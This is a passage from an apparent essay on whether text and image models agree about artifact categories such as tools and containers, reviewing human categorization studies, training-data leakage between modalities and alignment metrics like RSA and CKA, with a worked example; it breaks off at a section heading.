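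A larger comparison supports the same caution. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, examined 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They found each word's nearest neighbours using vectors learned from text in its own language, then checked whether the neighbours' translations were similarly close to the word's translation. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship aligned best. Words for artifacts aligned much less well, but so did words for natural kinds and common actions. Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers live near each other, share a history or have similar cultures.

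These scores measure how people write about things rather than which things their words refer to. Two languages could have words for the same set of kettles and still align poorly if writers in one country mention kettles with tea and writers in the other mention them with instant noodles. This may partly explain why the text-based results look less favourable than the container sorts.

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) compared meanings across languages using Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Meanings varied less across languages within a semantic domain than between domains, and concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones. If this holds for tools, the distances among hammers, saws and chisels should be fairly stable across languages, while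 the distances from tools to food or ceremonies should vary more. Koepke and colleagues found nearly the opposite between image and text models, whose representations were similar for broad categories but differed for the items within them. Both findings could be right because the comparisons are different, but together they suggest that image and text models do not differ on individual tools simply because of the language the text model was trained on.

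People's broad groupings look quite stable across language groups when they judge pictures instead of words. Sixty-four students at the University of Minnesota, native speakers of English, Japanese, Mandarin or Hmong, rated the similarity of all 741 pairs among 39 drawings. The ratings of all four groups produced a broad cluster of natural things and another of artifacts, with hand tools, vehicles and personal items as subdivisions. The main difference was that Hmong speakers rated humans and animals as less alike than English and Japanese speakers did. The students all took the test in English and shared a university, and the drawings included only three hand tools (a shovel, a hammer and a pair of scissors). The agreement is therefore good evidence about the distinction between tools and vehicles, but almost none about finer distinctions such as that between shovels and spades.

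### Whether artifacts form kinds at all

So far "category" has meant a grouping that people make. Some philosophers and psychologists think that artifacts also belong to real kinds, so that what an object is doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. If they are right, an experimenter could try to choose categories that match these kinds and treat names as an imperfect guide to them.

On Bloom's view, described earlier, something is a corkscrew because its maker intended to make a corkscrew and succeeded. Kelemen and Carey (2007) instead emphasize the function a designer creates an object to fulfil. They call this original intended function the artifact's essence and hold that it determines the object's surface properties, the uses it can actually serve and its kind. Their account suits the redundancy argument unusually well because that argument also explains an object's shape and use by its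 purpose.

Güngör (2023) cites the philosophers Crawford Elder, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes for the bolder claim that some artifact kinds have a mind-independent nature similar to that of natural kinds. Güngör also notes that natural kinds are less distinct from artifact kinds than they appear. Biologists have found no genetic essence unique to each species, because species keep evolving, and newer forms of essentialism allow essences to consist of relations to other things.

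Sloman and Malt argued in 2003 that people neither ascribe essences to artifacts nor treat them as belonging to kinds. In their view, people group objects in whatever way suits the task, so the same object belongs to many groupings, none of which is its true category. For example, people group a kitchen chair with stools when they need to seat extra guests and with stepladders when they need to change a light bulb.

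Their main evidence comes from stories in which an object's use changes. In one, somebody makes an object as a tea kettle and somebody else uses it as a watering can. Readers accepted both names, but their preference depended on how long the second use had lasted, which use the listener knew about, and how closely the object resembled ordinary kettles and watering cans. When Malt and Sloman asked other readers in 2007 what such an object *really* was, their answers favoured the maker's intention more, but the same practical factors still affected them.

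A defender of kinds could reply that the stories drew attention to practical matters. An experiment with 46 students at Lehigh University removed the stories. The students saw photographs of 20 objects and rated from 1 to 7 how sensible it was to say that each was really a stool, a ladder, a jar and so on. About half were told that the manufacturer had supplied the name, and the others that it came from an eBay seller who had found the object at a garage sale. The ratings were virtually identical in the two conditions, although the manufacturer's name should have produced higher ratings if the maker's intention determines the kind. The ratings had correlations of .98 and .96 with other students' ratings of how typical the objects looked. Another group rated whether the objects were *not* really stools and so on, and the less typical objects scored near the middle of the scale on both questions.

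Graded answers don't prove that membership is graded. People also rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 57, although both are equally odd. This is a good objection, but it works for odd numbers because mathematicians have a definition that doesn't depend on anybody's ratings, and nobody has such a definition of a stool. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people use the maker's intention to decide what an artifact is, but weaker evidence against the existence of artifact kinds that people are bad at identifying.

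The lack of a definition for artifact categories makes redundancy hard to test in practice. Even an experimenter who accepts Kelemen and Carey's account can't look up the designer's intention for thousands of photographed objects. Nor can an experimenter substitute judgments of function for category labels. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) concluded that judging an artifact's function and categorizing it draw on different information across development. It is better to record what share of speakers use each name for an object and to keep borderline cases with their divided votes. Forcing every object into one category would mean counting a model wrong for giving an uncertain answer where people are also uncertain.

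### How consistent people are

Overall similarity avoids some of these problems, provided that people's similarity judgments don't change with every way of asking for them. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, checked this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They estimated how people arrange these 30 items from three tasks:

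- Feature listing. Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed properties of each item, and four raters had checked which items had which properties. Items with more properties in common counted as more similar.
- Triplets. Eighteen American online workers chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a target word, 200 times each. A three-dimensional map fitted to 90% of the choices predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, about as well as one participant's choices agreed with another's.
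- Pairwise ratings. Ten American online workers rated all 435 pairs of items on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then measured how much variance the distances from each pair of tasks shared. It was high for all three pairs: 0.96 for feature listing and triplets, 0.84 for feature listing and pairwise ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and pairwise ratings. The two tasks in the lowest pair were both done in English by American workers, so the choice of task seems to have mattered more than the language, although no task was run in both languages.

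The choice of items limits what these figures can show about tools. People put tools and reptiles far apart whatever the task, and that split alone can produce a high score. Suppose two tasks agree on the split and on nothing else. Within each task, let the average gap between a mixed pair and a same-category pair be *g* times the random scatter in the distances. With 225 mixed pairs out of 435, the correlation between the tasks is

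*r* = 0.25*g*² / (0.25*g*² + 1).

For *g* = 6 this gives *r* = 0.90, or a shared variance of 0.81, even though similarities among the tools are uncorrelated across tasks. Suresh and colleagues used a related measure, the squared Procrustes correlation, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Their maps strongly separated living from non-living items and showed comparatively little structure within either group, except in the feature lists, where subtypes were clear.

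A text model and an image model can score well for the same reason, as in the earlier example of kitchen and garage tools. An experimenter studying artifact categories therefore has to compute the score among the tools alone. The experimenter should also collect human judgments for the tools alone, because those judgments show how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

Suresh and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its answers to each task resembled people's fairly well, but its arrangement of the items changed much more between tasks than people's did. This result is now dated, and some of the inconsistency may have come from GPT-3 handling the instructions badly. Among more than 75 later language models given triplets of everyday objects, fine-tuning to follow instructions was one of the strongest predictors of human-like choices, while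 parameter count had limited influence. However, matching people on one task is different from being consistent across several. GPT-3's inconsistency is another reason, besides Wentworth's, to compare models by their internal vectors rather than their answers.

### What THINGS and the Leuven norms offer

Experimenters can draw both artifacts and comparison objects from THINGS, a public collection that Martin Hebart and colleagues released in 2019. It contains 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, with at least 12 of each. It covers animals, plants and food as well as tools, furniture and vehicles, and lists different senses of an ambiguous word, such as the two kinds of bat, separately. Its creators have since added about 4.7 million human judgments of which object in a set of three is the odd one out, so experimenters can compare both models with people on the same items.

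However, the entries in THINGS began as English nouns. Using them as the categories means choosing the naming level, in English, before the test starts. The photographs are still useful for the other levels, but speakers of other languages would have to name them in their own languages.

The Leuven norms, which Simon De Deyne and colleagues published in 2008, include 129 animals and 166 artifacts. First, 1,003 participants listed ten features for each of six to ten words. The researchers combined the answers into around 2,600 features, and four raters judged whether each feature was true of each item. The collection also includes word frequencies and ratings of typicality, familiarity, imageability and similarity.

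An experimenter can use these features to measure how similar two tools are in form ("has a metal blade") and in function ("used for cutting wood"), then see which of the two a model's distances follow. The main drawback is that the features are limited to what people put into words. People are unlikely to list the exact curve of a hammer's claw, so the norms probably favour a text model slightly. The norms also start from words, so the experimenter has to supply the photographs.

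### Which objects to include

Any such test should include natural kinds as controls. Text and image models agree imperfectly about everything, so a low score on tools means little without the score on birds or minerals for comparison. The controls must also be as specific as the artifact categories. Distinguishing chisels from screwdrivers is comparable to distinguishing sparrows from finches, but not cats from sharks. Wild species and minerals make better controls than dogs, apples and roses, which are partly human products because breeders have shaped them to suit people's wants.

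The experimenter should also match objects for familiarity and frequency. Writers mention dogs far more often than corkscrews, so a text model might represent dogs better only because it had more training examples of them. Word frequency is a poor guide to the image model's training data, because people write about some things much more than they photograph them. The experimenter should therefore also estimate how many photographs of each object the image model is likely to have processed. Backgrounds can cause a similar problem. If the tool images are shop listings on plain white and the bird images show birds in trees, the image model has more context for the birds.

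The set should include objects that closely resemble each artifact. A chisel and a screwdriver both have a handle and a straight metal shaft, often with a flat tip, and differ mainly in that one cuts wood and the other turns screws. A model can tell a chisel from a giraffe without knowing anything about chisels, but telling it from a screwdriver requires information closer to the category being tested. Objects whose appearance doesn't match their use are harder still and need a separate design. For the text model, the experimenter should watch for names that reveal or confuse the answer. "Screwdriver" and "corkscrew" share a syllable that is irrelevant to whether the tools are alike, and "plane", "file" and "crane" each have a meaning unrelated to the object in the photograph. Short descriptions that omit the name avoid most of these problems.

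Finally, the names should come from several languages, preferably ones whose speakers divide the chosen objects differently, as English, Chinese and Spanish speakers do with containers. Native speakers should name the photographs directly, because translating an English list would preserve the English category boundaries. For example, *yizi* is a good translation of "chair", but an experimenter who relied on it would never learn that Chinese speakers don't call the padded armchair *yizi*.

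## Choosing models, and the problem of shared training data

After choosing the objects, an experimenter needs a text model and an image model that were trained separately. Critics often object that such pairs share training data, but "sharing training data" can mean two different things.

Agreement between the text and image models may mean category leakage, in which labels, captions or some other trace of language reached the image model in training, or images influenced the text model. Or it may mean that the data have a common human source. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so the same interests and habits shaped both, even if no language reached the image model.

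Suppose two witnesses describe the same burglar. If one of them read the other's statement first, their agreement is very weak evidence, because there is effectively only one witness. If both watched the burglary themselves, their agreement is good evidence, even though the burglar caused both statements. But if they watched from the same window, they probably missed the same things, and we can't infer from their agreement what someone across the street would have noticed.

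Leakage lets an image model get answers from language, which can inflate its agreement with text. In the earlier example with corkscrews and bottle openers, the verdicts from photographs were right only 60% of the time and matched the verdicts from text 59% of the time. Now suppose that half the photographs show packaging with the object's name on it, and that the image model can read. It identifies all of these objects correctly and 60% of the rest, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Its verdicts now match those from text 77% of the time, and the information they share rises from 0.02 bits to 0.22. This increase comes entirely from the printed names, because the shapes and surroundings of the objects are no more informative than before.

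A common human source is different because it is part of the redundancy claim. If people's purposes shape both the objects and the writing about them, photographs and texts must have a human cause in common, and an experimenter who insisted on channels without one would exclude what is being tested. The common source does limit the conclusion, much as the shared window does. Agreement shows that learners with a great deal of human data find the category, but not what a mind trained on other data would find.

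### Captions and class labels

Joint training, as in CLIP, is the most obvious way for information from text to leak into an image encoder, because learning the distinctions that caption writers regularly make can help the encoder match images to captions.

Class labels are nearly as direct. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, takes its classes from nouns in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Corkscrew is one of the 1,000 classes in the commonly used version, ImageNet-1k, so a network trained to predict these classes got the category from people's labels. Experiments that transfer steering directions between ImageNet classifiers and language models have the same problem.

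In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three image models with the same architecture but different exposure to language. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet-50 from images with class labels, and CLIP from images with captions. The researchers measured how well the distances between objects in each model matched people's similarity judgments, using sets of 95 animals and artifacts, 14 fruits and vegetables, and 720 objects from THINGS. CLIP matched the judgments best, followed by ResNet-50 and then MoCo. After the researchers removed what the three models had in common, CLIP's closest pairs of objects tended to be related in meaning, while MoCo's tended to look alike.

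Language therefore probably changes how an image model arranges objects, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because CLIP also learned from an unusually large dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's size may account for much of CLIP's performance. The three models also had a good deal in common, with correlations between their tables of distances ranging from 0.43 to 0.63.

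Chen and colleagues also studied 33 stroke patients. In patients with a weaker connection between the visual cortex and a language area, CLIP predicted visual brain activity less well and MoCo predicted it better. This suggests that language affects how people process images, so a close match with human judgments may partly reflect the language that the experimenter is trying to keep out. Such a match is therefore a poor reason to choose an image model for this test.

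Training an image model on captions makes surprisingly little difference to one overall measure of its agreement with a language model. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, rotated one model's vectors onto another's and then compared the direction from one item to another in both models. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On captioned Flickr photographs, the language model Llama3-8B scored 0.311 with a CLIP model and 0.306 with a DINO model of similar size trained without captions. Caption training therefore can't be the main reason that image and text models agree on this measure. It could still matter for telling one kitchen tool from another, because such distinctions hardly affect an average over everyday scenes.

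Labels can also affect the comparison after training. When Shang and colleagues averaged the vectors within each ImageNet class before comparing models, agreement between vision and language models rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Averaging is a reasonable way to compare how two models arrange predefined categories, but it can't show that either model would have grouped the photographs that way by itself, because the experimenter did the grouping.

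### Photographs selected for their likeness to labelled ones

DINOv2, the image model in many of the comparisons above, is self-supervised, meaning it trained without labels or captions. But its training photographs were not a neutral sample.

*DINOv2* (2023) describes how Meta researchers started with 1.2 billion images from web pages and selected those that resembled images in existing research collections, most of them labelled. A network trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, converted every image into a vector. The pipeline then retrieved the four most similar web images for each photograph in ImageNet-22k and 32 for each photograph in ImageNet-1k. For smaller collections, such as those of cars, food and pets, it took up to a million images from matching clusters. The resulting training set had 142 million images, of which about 112 million (79%)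 were either ImageNet-22k photographs or web images retrieved because they resembled photographs in either version of ImageNet.

DINOv2's data pipeline uses no text, and the model never receives labels or any other indication of which images belong together. But the pipeline retrieved an average of about 41,000 web images for each ImageNet-1k class, so DINOv2 probably trained on tens of thousands of images that resembled labelled corkscrews. This retrieval makes typical corkscrews more common in the data and may leave out odd objects that resemble nothing in the labelled collections. Categories could then look more sharply separated in the training set than they are in the world, which is a serious problem when the dispute is about whether artifact categories have natural boundaries.

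*DINOv3* (2025) describes a larger collection with a similar dependence. Meta's researchers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, clustered them using DINOv2's vectors, and sampled evenly from the clusters. They added images retrieved for their similarity to chosen datasets, and then several public datasets in full. A tenth of the training used batches drawn only from ImageNet-1k. Its 1.28 million photographs make up less than 0.1% of the collection, so they were used more than a hundred times as often as they would have been under uniform sampling.

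Both teams also trained comparison models on unselected images, and then tested how accurately a classifier could identify categories from each model's vectors:

| Test | DINOv2: unselected images | DINOv2: selected images | DINOv3: unselected images | DINOv3: selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k classes | 83.3% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| ObjectNet, mostly household objects in unusual positions | not given | not given | 70.3% | 72.8% |
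| iNaturalist 2021, species of plants and animals | 76.4% | 86.4% | 70.1% | 87.0% |

The small differences in the first two rows are reassuring because they indicate that most of the information needed to recover these categories was already in images not selected using labels. Removing the ImageNet-1k classes from ImageNet-22k before training also lowered accuracy on those classes only slightly, from 85.9% to 85.3%, though many closely related classes remained.

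Data selection seems to matter more for how objects are arranged. In DINOv3, it raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 80.1% to 84.6%, a larger gain than it gave the classifier. Retrieving images similar to those in chosen datasets reached 84.0% on its own, while clustering alone reached only 79.4%. Many agreement scores depend on nearest neighbours, so retrieval could affect them even where the categories were recoverable without it.

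The third row shows a possible problem with the controls, because selecting training images helped with species far more than with household objects. The tests aren't equally hard, since iNaturalist requires much finer distinctions. Even so, if a model was trained on selected images, natural kinds could look better encoded than artifacts simply because of how its developers chose the images.

Text can also guide the selection of training images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) introduced Web-SSL, self-supervised models trained on images from the MetaCLIP collection. The makers of MetaCLIP matched a list of keywords against captions and resampled the results to even out the keywords, a procedure that *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) analyses mathematically. A Web-SSL model never processes the captions, but a photograph may be in its training set because the caption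 contains the word "corkscrew". The captions also influence the ratio of corkscrews to hammers in the training set.

### Words visible in photographs

An image model can get an object's name from text on boxes, shop signs and price tags. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, cite earlier work which found that roughly half of CLIP's training images contain text, and that most of those images have captions that repeat the text. In October 2026 they reported a study of whether image models connect written words with pictures of the things the words name.

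The researchers rendered words such as "horse" as images in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds, and gave them to image models along with photographs of the objects the words name. They trained a simple classifier to tell 143 kinds of object apart using a model's vectors for the photographs, then tested it on the vectors for the rendered words. They also trained a classifier on the words and tested it on the photographs. If the model represents a word and the object it names in similar ways, a classifier trained on one should work on the other. They repeated this at every layer of each network, and again with the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

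The study compared three models with about a billion parameters each: a CLIP model, a DINO model, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. In CLIP, transfer between photographs and words rose sharply in roughly the last tenth of the network. In DINO and MAE, it stayed near chance at every layer, although both models' vectors were good enough for sorting photographs and words separately.

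A second test used 90 pairs of similar-looking words, such as "horse" and "house". In CLIP's deepest layers, a photograph of a horse was closer to the word "horse" than to "house" by a growing margin. DINO and MAE showed no such preference.

A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on eight billion images, was the first of the models without language training to show clear transfer. Its vectors for rendered words also grouped the words much better into ten broad kinds, including tools, furniture, vehicles and clothing. It isn't clear whether the extra parameters or the extra images made the difference. When two smaller DINO models were trained on the same two billion images, the one with two billion parameters was better than the one with 300 million mainly at surface features of words, such as which letters they contained. Training on text-rich images helped only modestly.

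The largest vision-only models are usually the most capable, but they may also have learned some word meanings from writing in photographs. If a 7B model agrees with a text model about tools more than a 1B model does, that writing could explain part of the difference. An experimenter who wants to attribute agreement to the objects themselves should therefore include a model of around a billion parameters, even if a larger one scores better.

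Near-baseline transfer doesn't rule out all leakage from visible words. A small model might group boxes labeled CORKSCREW by the pattern of the letters, without connecting the word to an unboxed corkscrew. It might also represent words and photographs in separate regions of its vector space that have similar layouts. A classifier trained in one region could then fail in the other even though the model had learned some of the correspondence between words and photographs.

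### Captions in text corpora

Text models have a similar problem, because web text includes captions, product listings and the short descriptions attached to images for blind readers. Descriptions of what things look like are still a legitimate part of the text channel. A language model trained on captions has no access to anything in the photographs that the caption writers left out.

Automatically generated captions are a bigger problem because, like the caption pairs discussed earlier, they can carry information from an image model into the text. Language models trained on text collected before automatic captioners became common avoid most of this, but they are older and usually weaker.

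The experimenter should also exclude any language model that was trained on images, even if it was later used only for text. With an open model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training text, the experimenter can search that text for captions instead of guessing how many it contains.

### Ranking the image models

The table lists common types of image model from the least to the most separate from language. The order of the middle rows is debatable because no common scale exists for comparing selection by captions with selection by likeness to labelled photographs.

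| Type of image model | How language reaches it | How people's choices shape its images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and similar models | Captions are part of the training task | People photograph, caption and post the images |
| Classifiers such as ResNet-50 | Class names are the training targets | People collect photographs for each class |
| Self-supervised models trained on ImageNet | Every photograph is there to illustrate a WordNet noun | Same as above |
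| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Likeness to labelled photographs helps to select the images | Web pages and Instagram posts |
| Web-SSL models | Caption keywords select the images, and many images contain writing | Web pages |
| Self-supervised models trained on unselected web images | Writing visible in the images | People decide what to photograph and post |
| Self-supervised models trained on a child's head-mounted camera | Writing on packaging, toys and books | Families decide what to own and where to keep it |

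Comparing models from different rows can show how much leakage matters, but the rows also differ in the amount and quality of data. The 1B DINO, MAE and CLIP models that Karki and colleagues used are better for this purpose because they trained on images from the same source, and only CLIP learned from the captions. Captions probably aren't responsible for agreement with a text model about tools if all three models show it to a similar extent, but they probably are if only CLIP shows it.

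The models in the last row come closest to learning from images that nobody composed. Their best-known source is SAYCam, recordings from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week, from around six months to two and a half years old. The footage is full of household objects, often blurred, half hidden or upside down.

In a 2024 study, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained self-supervised models on 200 hours of video from one of these children. Across a range of visual tests, the best models averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet. Without labels, they learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, although they focused on objects less than the ImageNet models did. Other models, trained on the same video to complete partly hidden objects, got the rough outline, colour and orientation right but struggled with finer details.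 Results for the other two children were very similar.

In another 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added language, training a model on 61 hours of one child's video and transcripts of what people were saying. Given a word such as "ball", "crib" or "chair" and four frames from the child's recordings, the model picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On clean photographs of objects from outside the recordings, it was right only about 35% of the time. This model belongs near CLIP in the ranking because the transcripts supplied the objects' names.

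The image-only results are quite good evidence that a learner can find broad household categories without a photographer's help, but much weaker evidence that it can make fine distinctions. A corkscrew differs from a bottle opener mainly in small parts, and the models that had to complete objects were weak on fine detail. If such a model failed to separate the two, the reason might only be that 200 hours of shaky video is too little. Human choices also shape what a child sees, since somebody bought the crib, put it in a bedroom and placed the child inside.

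### The shared-source objection

Removing every trace of language from the images would not satisfy a critic who objects that the images and the text both come from people.

Photographs mostly show things that people found worth photographing, framed in ways that people like. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, at a resolution that suits human viewers. Writers describe the same subjects for the same audiences. Wikipedia, ImageNet and the rest of the web are therefore more like several samples of one environment than several independent environments. Models trained on them would probably agree about cars and chairs whether or not those categories would matter to anyone outside human society, and their similar architectures and training methods make agreement even more likely.

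Adding satellite pictures and medical scans doesn't remove the human influence, because people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. A model trained only on simulated quantum systems or on folding proteins might learn categories with no counterpart in ImageNet. The critic concludes that agreement between current models is evidence about human records, not about which categories any capable mind would form.

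A defender of redundancy should concede most of this. The best reply is that regularities made by humans are still regularities in the world. Corkscrews remain similar to one another when nobody is photographing or writing about them, and a visitor with its own instruments could discover the similarity. Human interests explain why models are trained on so many pictures of kitchens and so few of the ocean floor, but they don't by themselves explain why the objects in those kitchens fall into the groups they do.

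This reply works well for the objects themselves but poorly for how people present them. Sellers photograph corkscrews beside wine glasses and hammers on workbenches because they already classify them as wine accessories and building tools, and writers mention them alongside the same things. An image model and a text model could agree about the two objects because of this habit, even if the objects themselves were hard to tell apart. A visitor that took its own pictures might not find the same pattern. When agreement depends on such staging, the critic is right that it reflects how people keep records.

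The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about minds trained on other data. The redundancy claim applies only to learners that have data about humans and some reason to model them, so a protein model without a corkscrew category is not a counterexample. A harder case is a learner that observes human life without relying on human records, such as a robot that explores houses with its own sensors. Agreement between a text model and a model trained on web photographs gives some reason to expect the robot would find the category. A model trained on head-camera images would provide stronger evidence if it agreed with the text model, because nobody composed those images for an audience.

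Shang and colleagues accept that models at the current scale can't be completely independent. Most of the language models they tested were trained on overlapping web crawls, books and Wikipedia, and the image models trained on captioned web images also overlap. They give three reasons to think this overlap doesn't explain all the agreement they found. Text and image models share few files even when they share websites. Image models trained on very different collections still agree with each other. Finally, untrained networks with the same architectures score near zero, so architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement.

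These are good answers to the worry that the models trained on the same files, but not to the shared-source objection, since different files can still record the same human habits. Shang and colleagues say that separating shared training data from shared structure in the world remains an open question.

### Checks for independence

An experimenter can still remove some of the shared influences one at a time and see whether agreement about artifacts survives.

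To check for reading, an experimenter could train an image model only on images without visible writing. Some of the Web-SSL models were trained the opposite way, only on images with text. Karki and colleagues report that the milder of the Web-SSL filters kept 50.3% of the collection, so removing images with text would discard about half the data. Because less data could lower agreement by itself, the fair comparison is with a model trained on a random half of the original images. Removing images with text would also exclude more packaged tools than wild birds, so the experimenter would need to rebalance the artifacts and natural kinds afterwards.

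An experimenter without the budget for retraining can cover any writing in the test photographs and run Karki and colleagues' word test on the chosen artifacts. If the image model places an image of the word "chisel" no closer to photographs of chisels than an image of a similar-looking word, it probably hasn't learned what the word means.

Removing captions works similarly for text. Many captions are easy to find because web pages mark them. The experimenter would train two small language models on equal amounts of text, one with captions and one without. If agreement about tools is only slightly lower without captions, stories, manuals and other ordinary writing must contain most of the relevant information.

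Training text and image models on data from different populations helps test whether their agreement depends on habits particular to one culture. An experimenter could pair a model trained on Mandarin text with one trained on photographs from Argentinian homes, so that hardly anyone contributed to both. Training both kinds of model for each population and comparing all four pairings is more informative. If a text model agrees more with the image model from its own population than with the other, the difference gives a rough estimate of how much agreement depends on local habits. Global trade weakens this check, since people in both populations may own the same mass-produced corkscrew. The check also can't remove the effect of habits that all people share.

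Experimenters can use new inventions to keep one model from learning about an artifact in training. Fidget spinners became popular in 2017, so a language model trained only on text from before 2015 would have learned almost nothing about them, while a recent image model might have processed thousands of photographs. The experimenter could give the language model a description that omits the name and see whether it places the object near the same toys and tools as the image model does. If it does, older text contains enough about other objects to place a new one. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the category was missing from the text by design. Truly new artifacts are also rare. A smartwatch looks like a watch, so an older image model could place it correctly without having learned about smartwatches.

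Synthetic worlds are the only setting in which the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. A program could generate tools whose shapes depend partly on their purposes, render pictures of them, and describe them in an invented language. Because the program controls how much the pictures and the descriptions each reveal about purpose, the experimenter can check whether agreement between the trained models rises and falls with the information the two share. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and others in which agreement depended on the balance between shared and unique information. The program could also leak category names into a known fraction of the pictures to show how large a leak must be to change the result.

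Shang and colleagues ran a simpler version to test their measure. They generated pairs of vectors with a known correlation, fitted an alignment on 50,000 pairs, and measured agreement on separate data. When the true correlation was 0.5, an alignment limited to rotation and reflection scored 0.496, and an unrestricted linear map scored 0.588. Across correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, the rotation-based score was too low by 0.004 on average, and the linear map's score was too high by 0.063. This is good evidence that the rotation-based score is accurate on data of this kind, but the experiment involved no model training. A full synthetic world would also test whether training extracts the shared information.

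## Scoring agreement between a text model and an image model

From the chosen objects and models, the experimenter gets two sets of vectors, one from photographs and one from texts. Measuring their agreement takes five steps.

1. Collect paired items. Each item is a photograph and a text about the same object or scene.
2. Extract vectors. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces vectors. For an image, researchers usually take the class token, an extra vector that summarizes the whole picture. For a text, they average the vectors of all its tokens. They then cap extreme values and scale every vector to length one.
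3. Choose layers. Most researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the highest score.
4. Compute similarities within each model. For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, and one minus the cosine can serve as a distance. Each model then has a table with an entry for every pair of items.
5. Compare the two tables.

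Several of these choices came from trial and error. Huh and colleagues also tried using only a text's last token, but found no strong agreement with images. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that agreement peaks in the middle-to-late layers of both kinds of model, so the final layer is also a poor default. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compares every layer of a DINOv3 model with every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. The best match was between layers 21 and 30, and the final layers never gave the highest score. About 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120.

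Averaging over several texts or photographs per item can raise agreement. When He and colleagues averaged the vectors of different captions for the same image, agreement rose until they had about ten captions. Averaging generated images of the same caption helped up to about seven. Neither helped when they shuffled the pairs, so the gain depended on the captions and images matching. An experimenter can safely average several photographs of one chisel, but averaging photographs of many chisels, as Shang and colleagues did with their class averages, would group the chisels before testing whether the models do.

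### Three ways to compare the tables

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares which items each model places closest together. Let N_A(*i*) be the *k* items nearest to item *i* in model A, and N_B(*i*) the same for model B. For *n* items, the score is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*,

the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Unrelated models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, nor does anything outside the nearest *k*.

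Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses every pair of items. The experimenter lists the N = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances in each model, ranks each list from closest to farthest, and correlates the ranks. If no distances are tied, this gives

RSA = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is 1 if both models put all the pairs in the same order, and 0 on average if they are unrelated.

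Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables of inner products. Centring a table means subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. If K and L are the centred tables,

CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² · Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²).

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the items vary most. If two models share two directions, and the first has ten times the variance of the second in both models, the first gets a hundred times the weight. The correlations of 1/82 and 81/82 in the earlier examples with corkscrews and kitchen tools were CKA scores.

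Rotating a model's vectors changes none of these scores, so all three would equal 1 if the conditions of Balestriero and LeCun's theorem held exactly. (Shang and colleagues' measure instead compares the directions from one concept to another.)

### Six objects by hand

Suppose a text model and an image model give the following distances between six objects. The text model's distances are above the diagonal, and the image model's are below it. For each model, these invented distances run from 1 for the closest pair to 15 for the farthest, so each distance is also its rank.

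| | Hammer | Mallet | Screwdriver | Mug | Bowl | Kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | – | 3 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Mallet | 1 | – | 4 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Screwdriver | 6 | 5 | – | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Mug | 12 | 8 | 13 | – | 5 | 2 |
| Bowl | 9 | 4 | 15 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Kettle | 11 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 7 | – |

With *k* = 2, every tool's nearest neighbours in the text model are the other two tools, and every kitchen item's are the other two kitchen items. The image model differs only for the mallet and the bowl, perhaps because both are wooden. The mallet's neighbours there are the hammer and the bowl, and the bowl's are the mug and the mallet. Four objects therefore keep both neighbours across the two models and two keep one, so the score is (4 × 1 + 2 × ½)/6 ≈ 0.83. The score expected by chance is 2/5 = 0.40.

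For RSA, the squared rank differences over the 15 pairs add up to 204, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 204/(15 × 224) ≈ 0.64. The expected correlation by chance is 0.

The models agree on which objects are tools but on very little else, even though both scores look good. In the text model, pairs from the same group have an average rank of 3.5 and mixed pairs 11. In the image model, the averages are 4 and 10.7. The difference between same-group and mixed pairs accounts for all of the correlation, which is very slightly negative without it. Among the three tools, the text model places the hammer closest to the screwdriver, perhaps because writers often mention the two together, while the image model places it closest to the mallet, which it resembles. RSA for the tools alone is −0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how a good overall score can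 hide disagreement about tools.

### The original experiment

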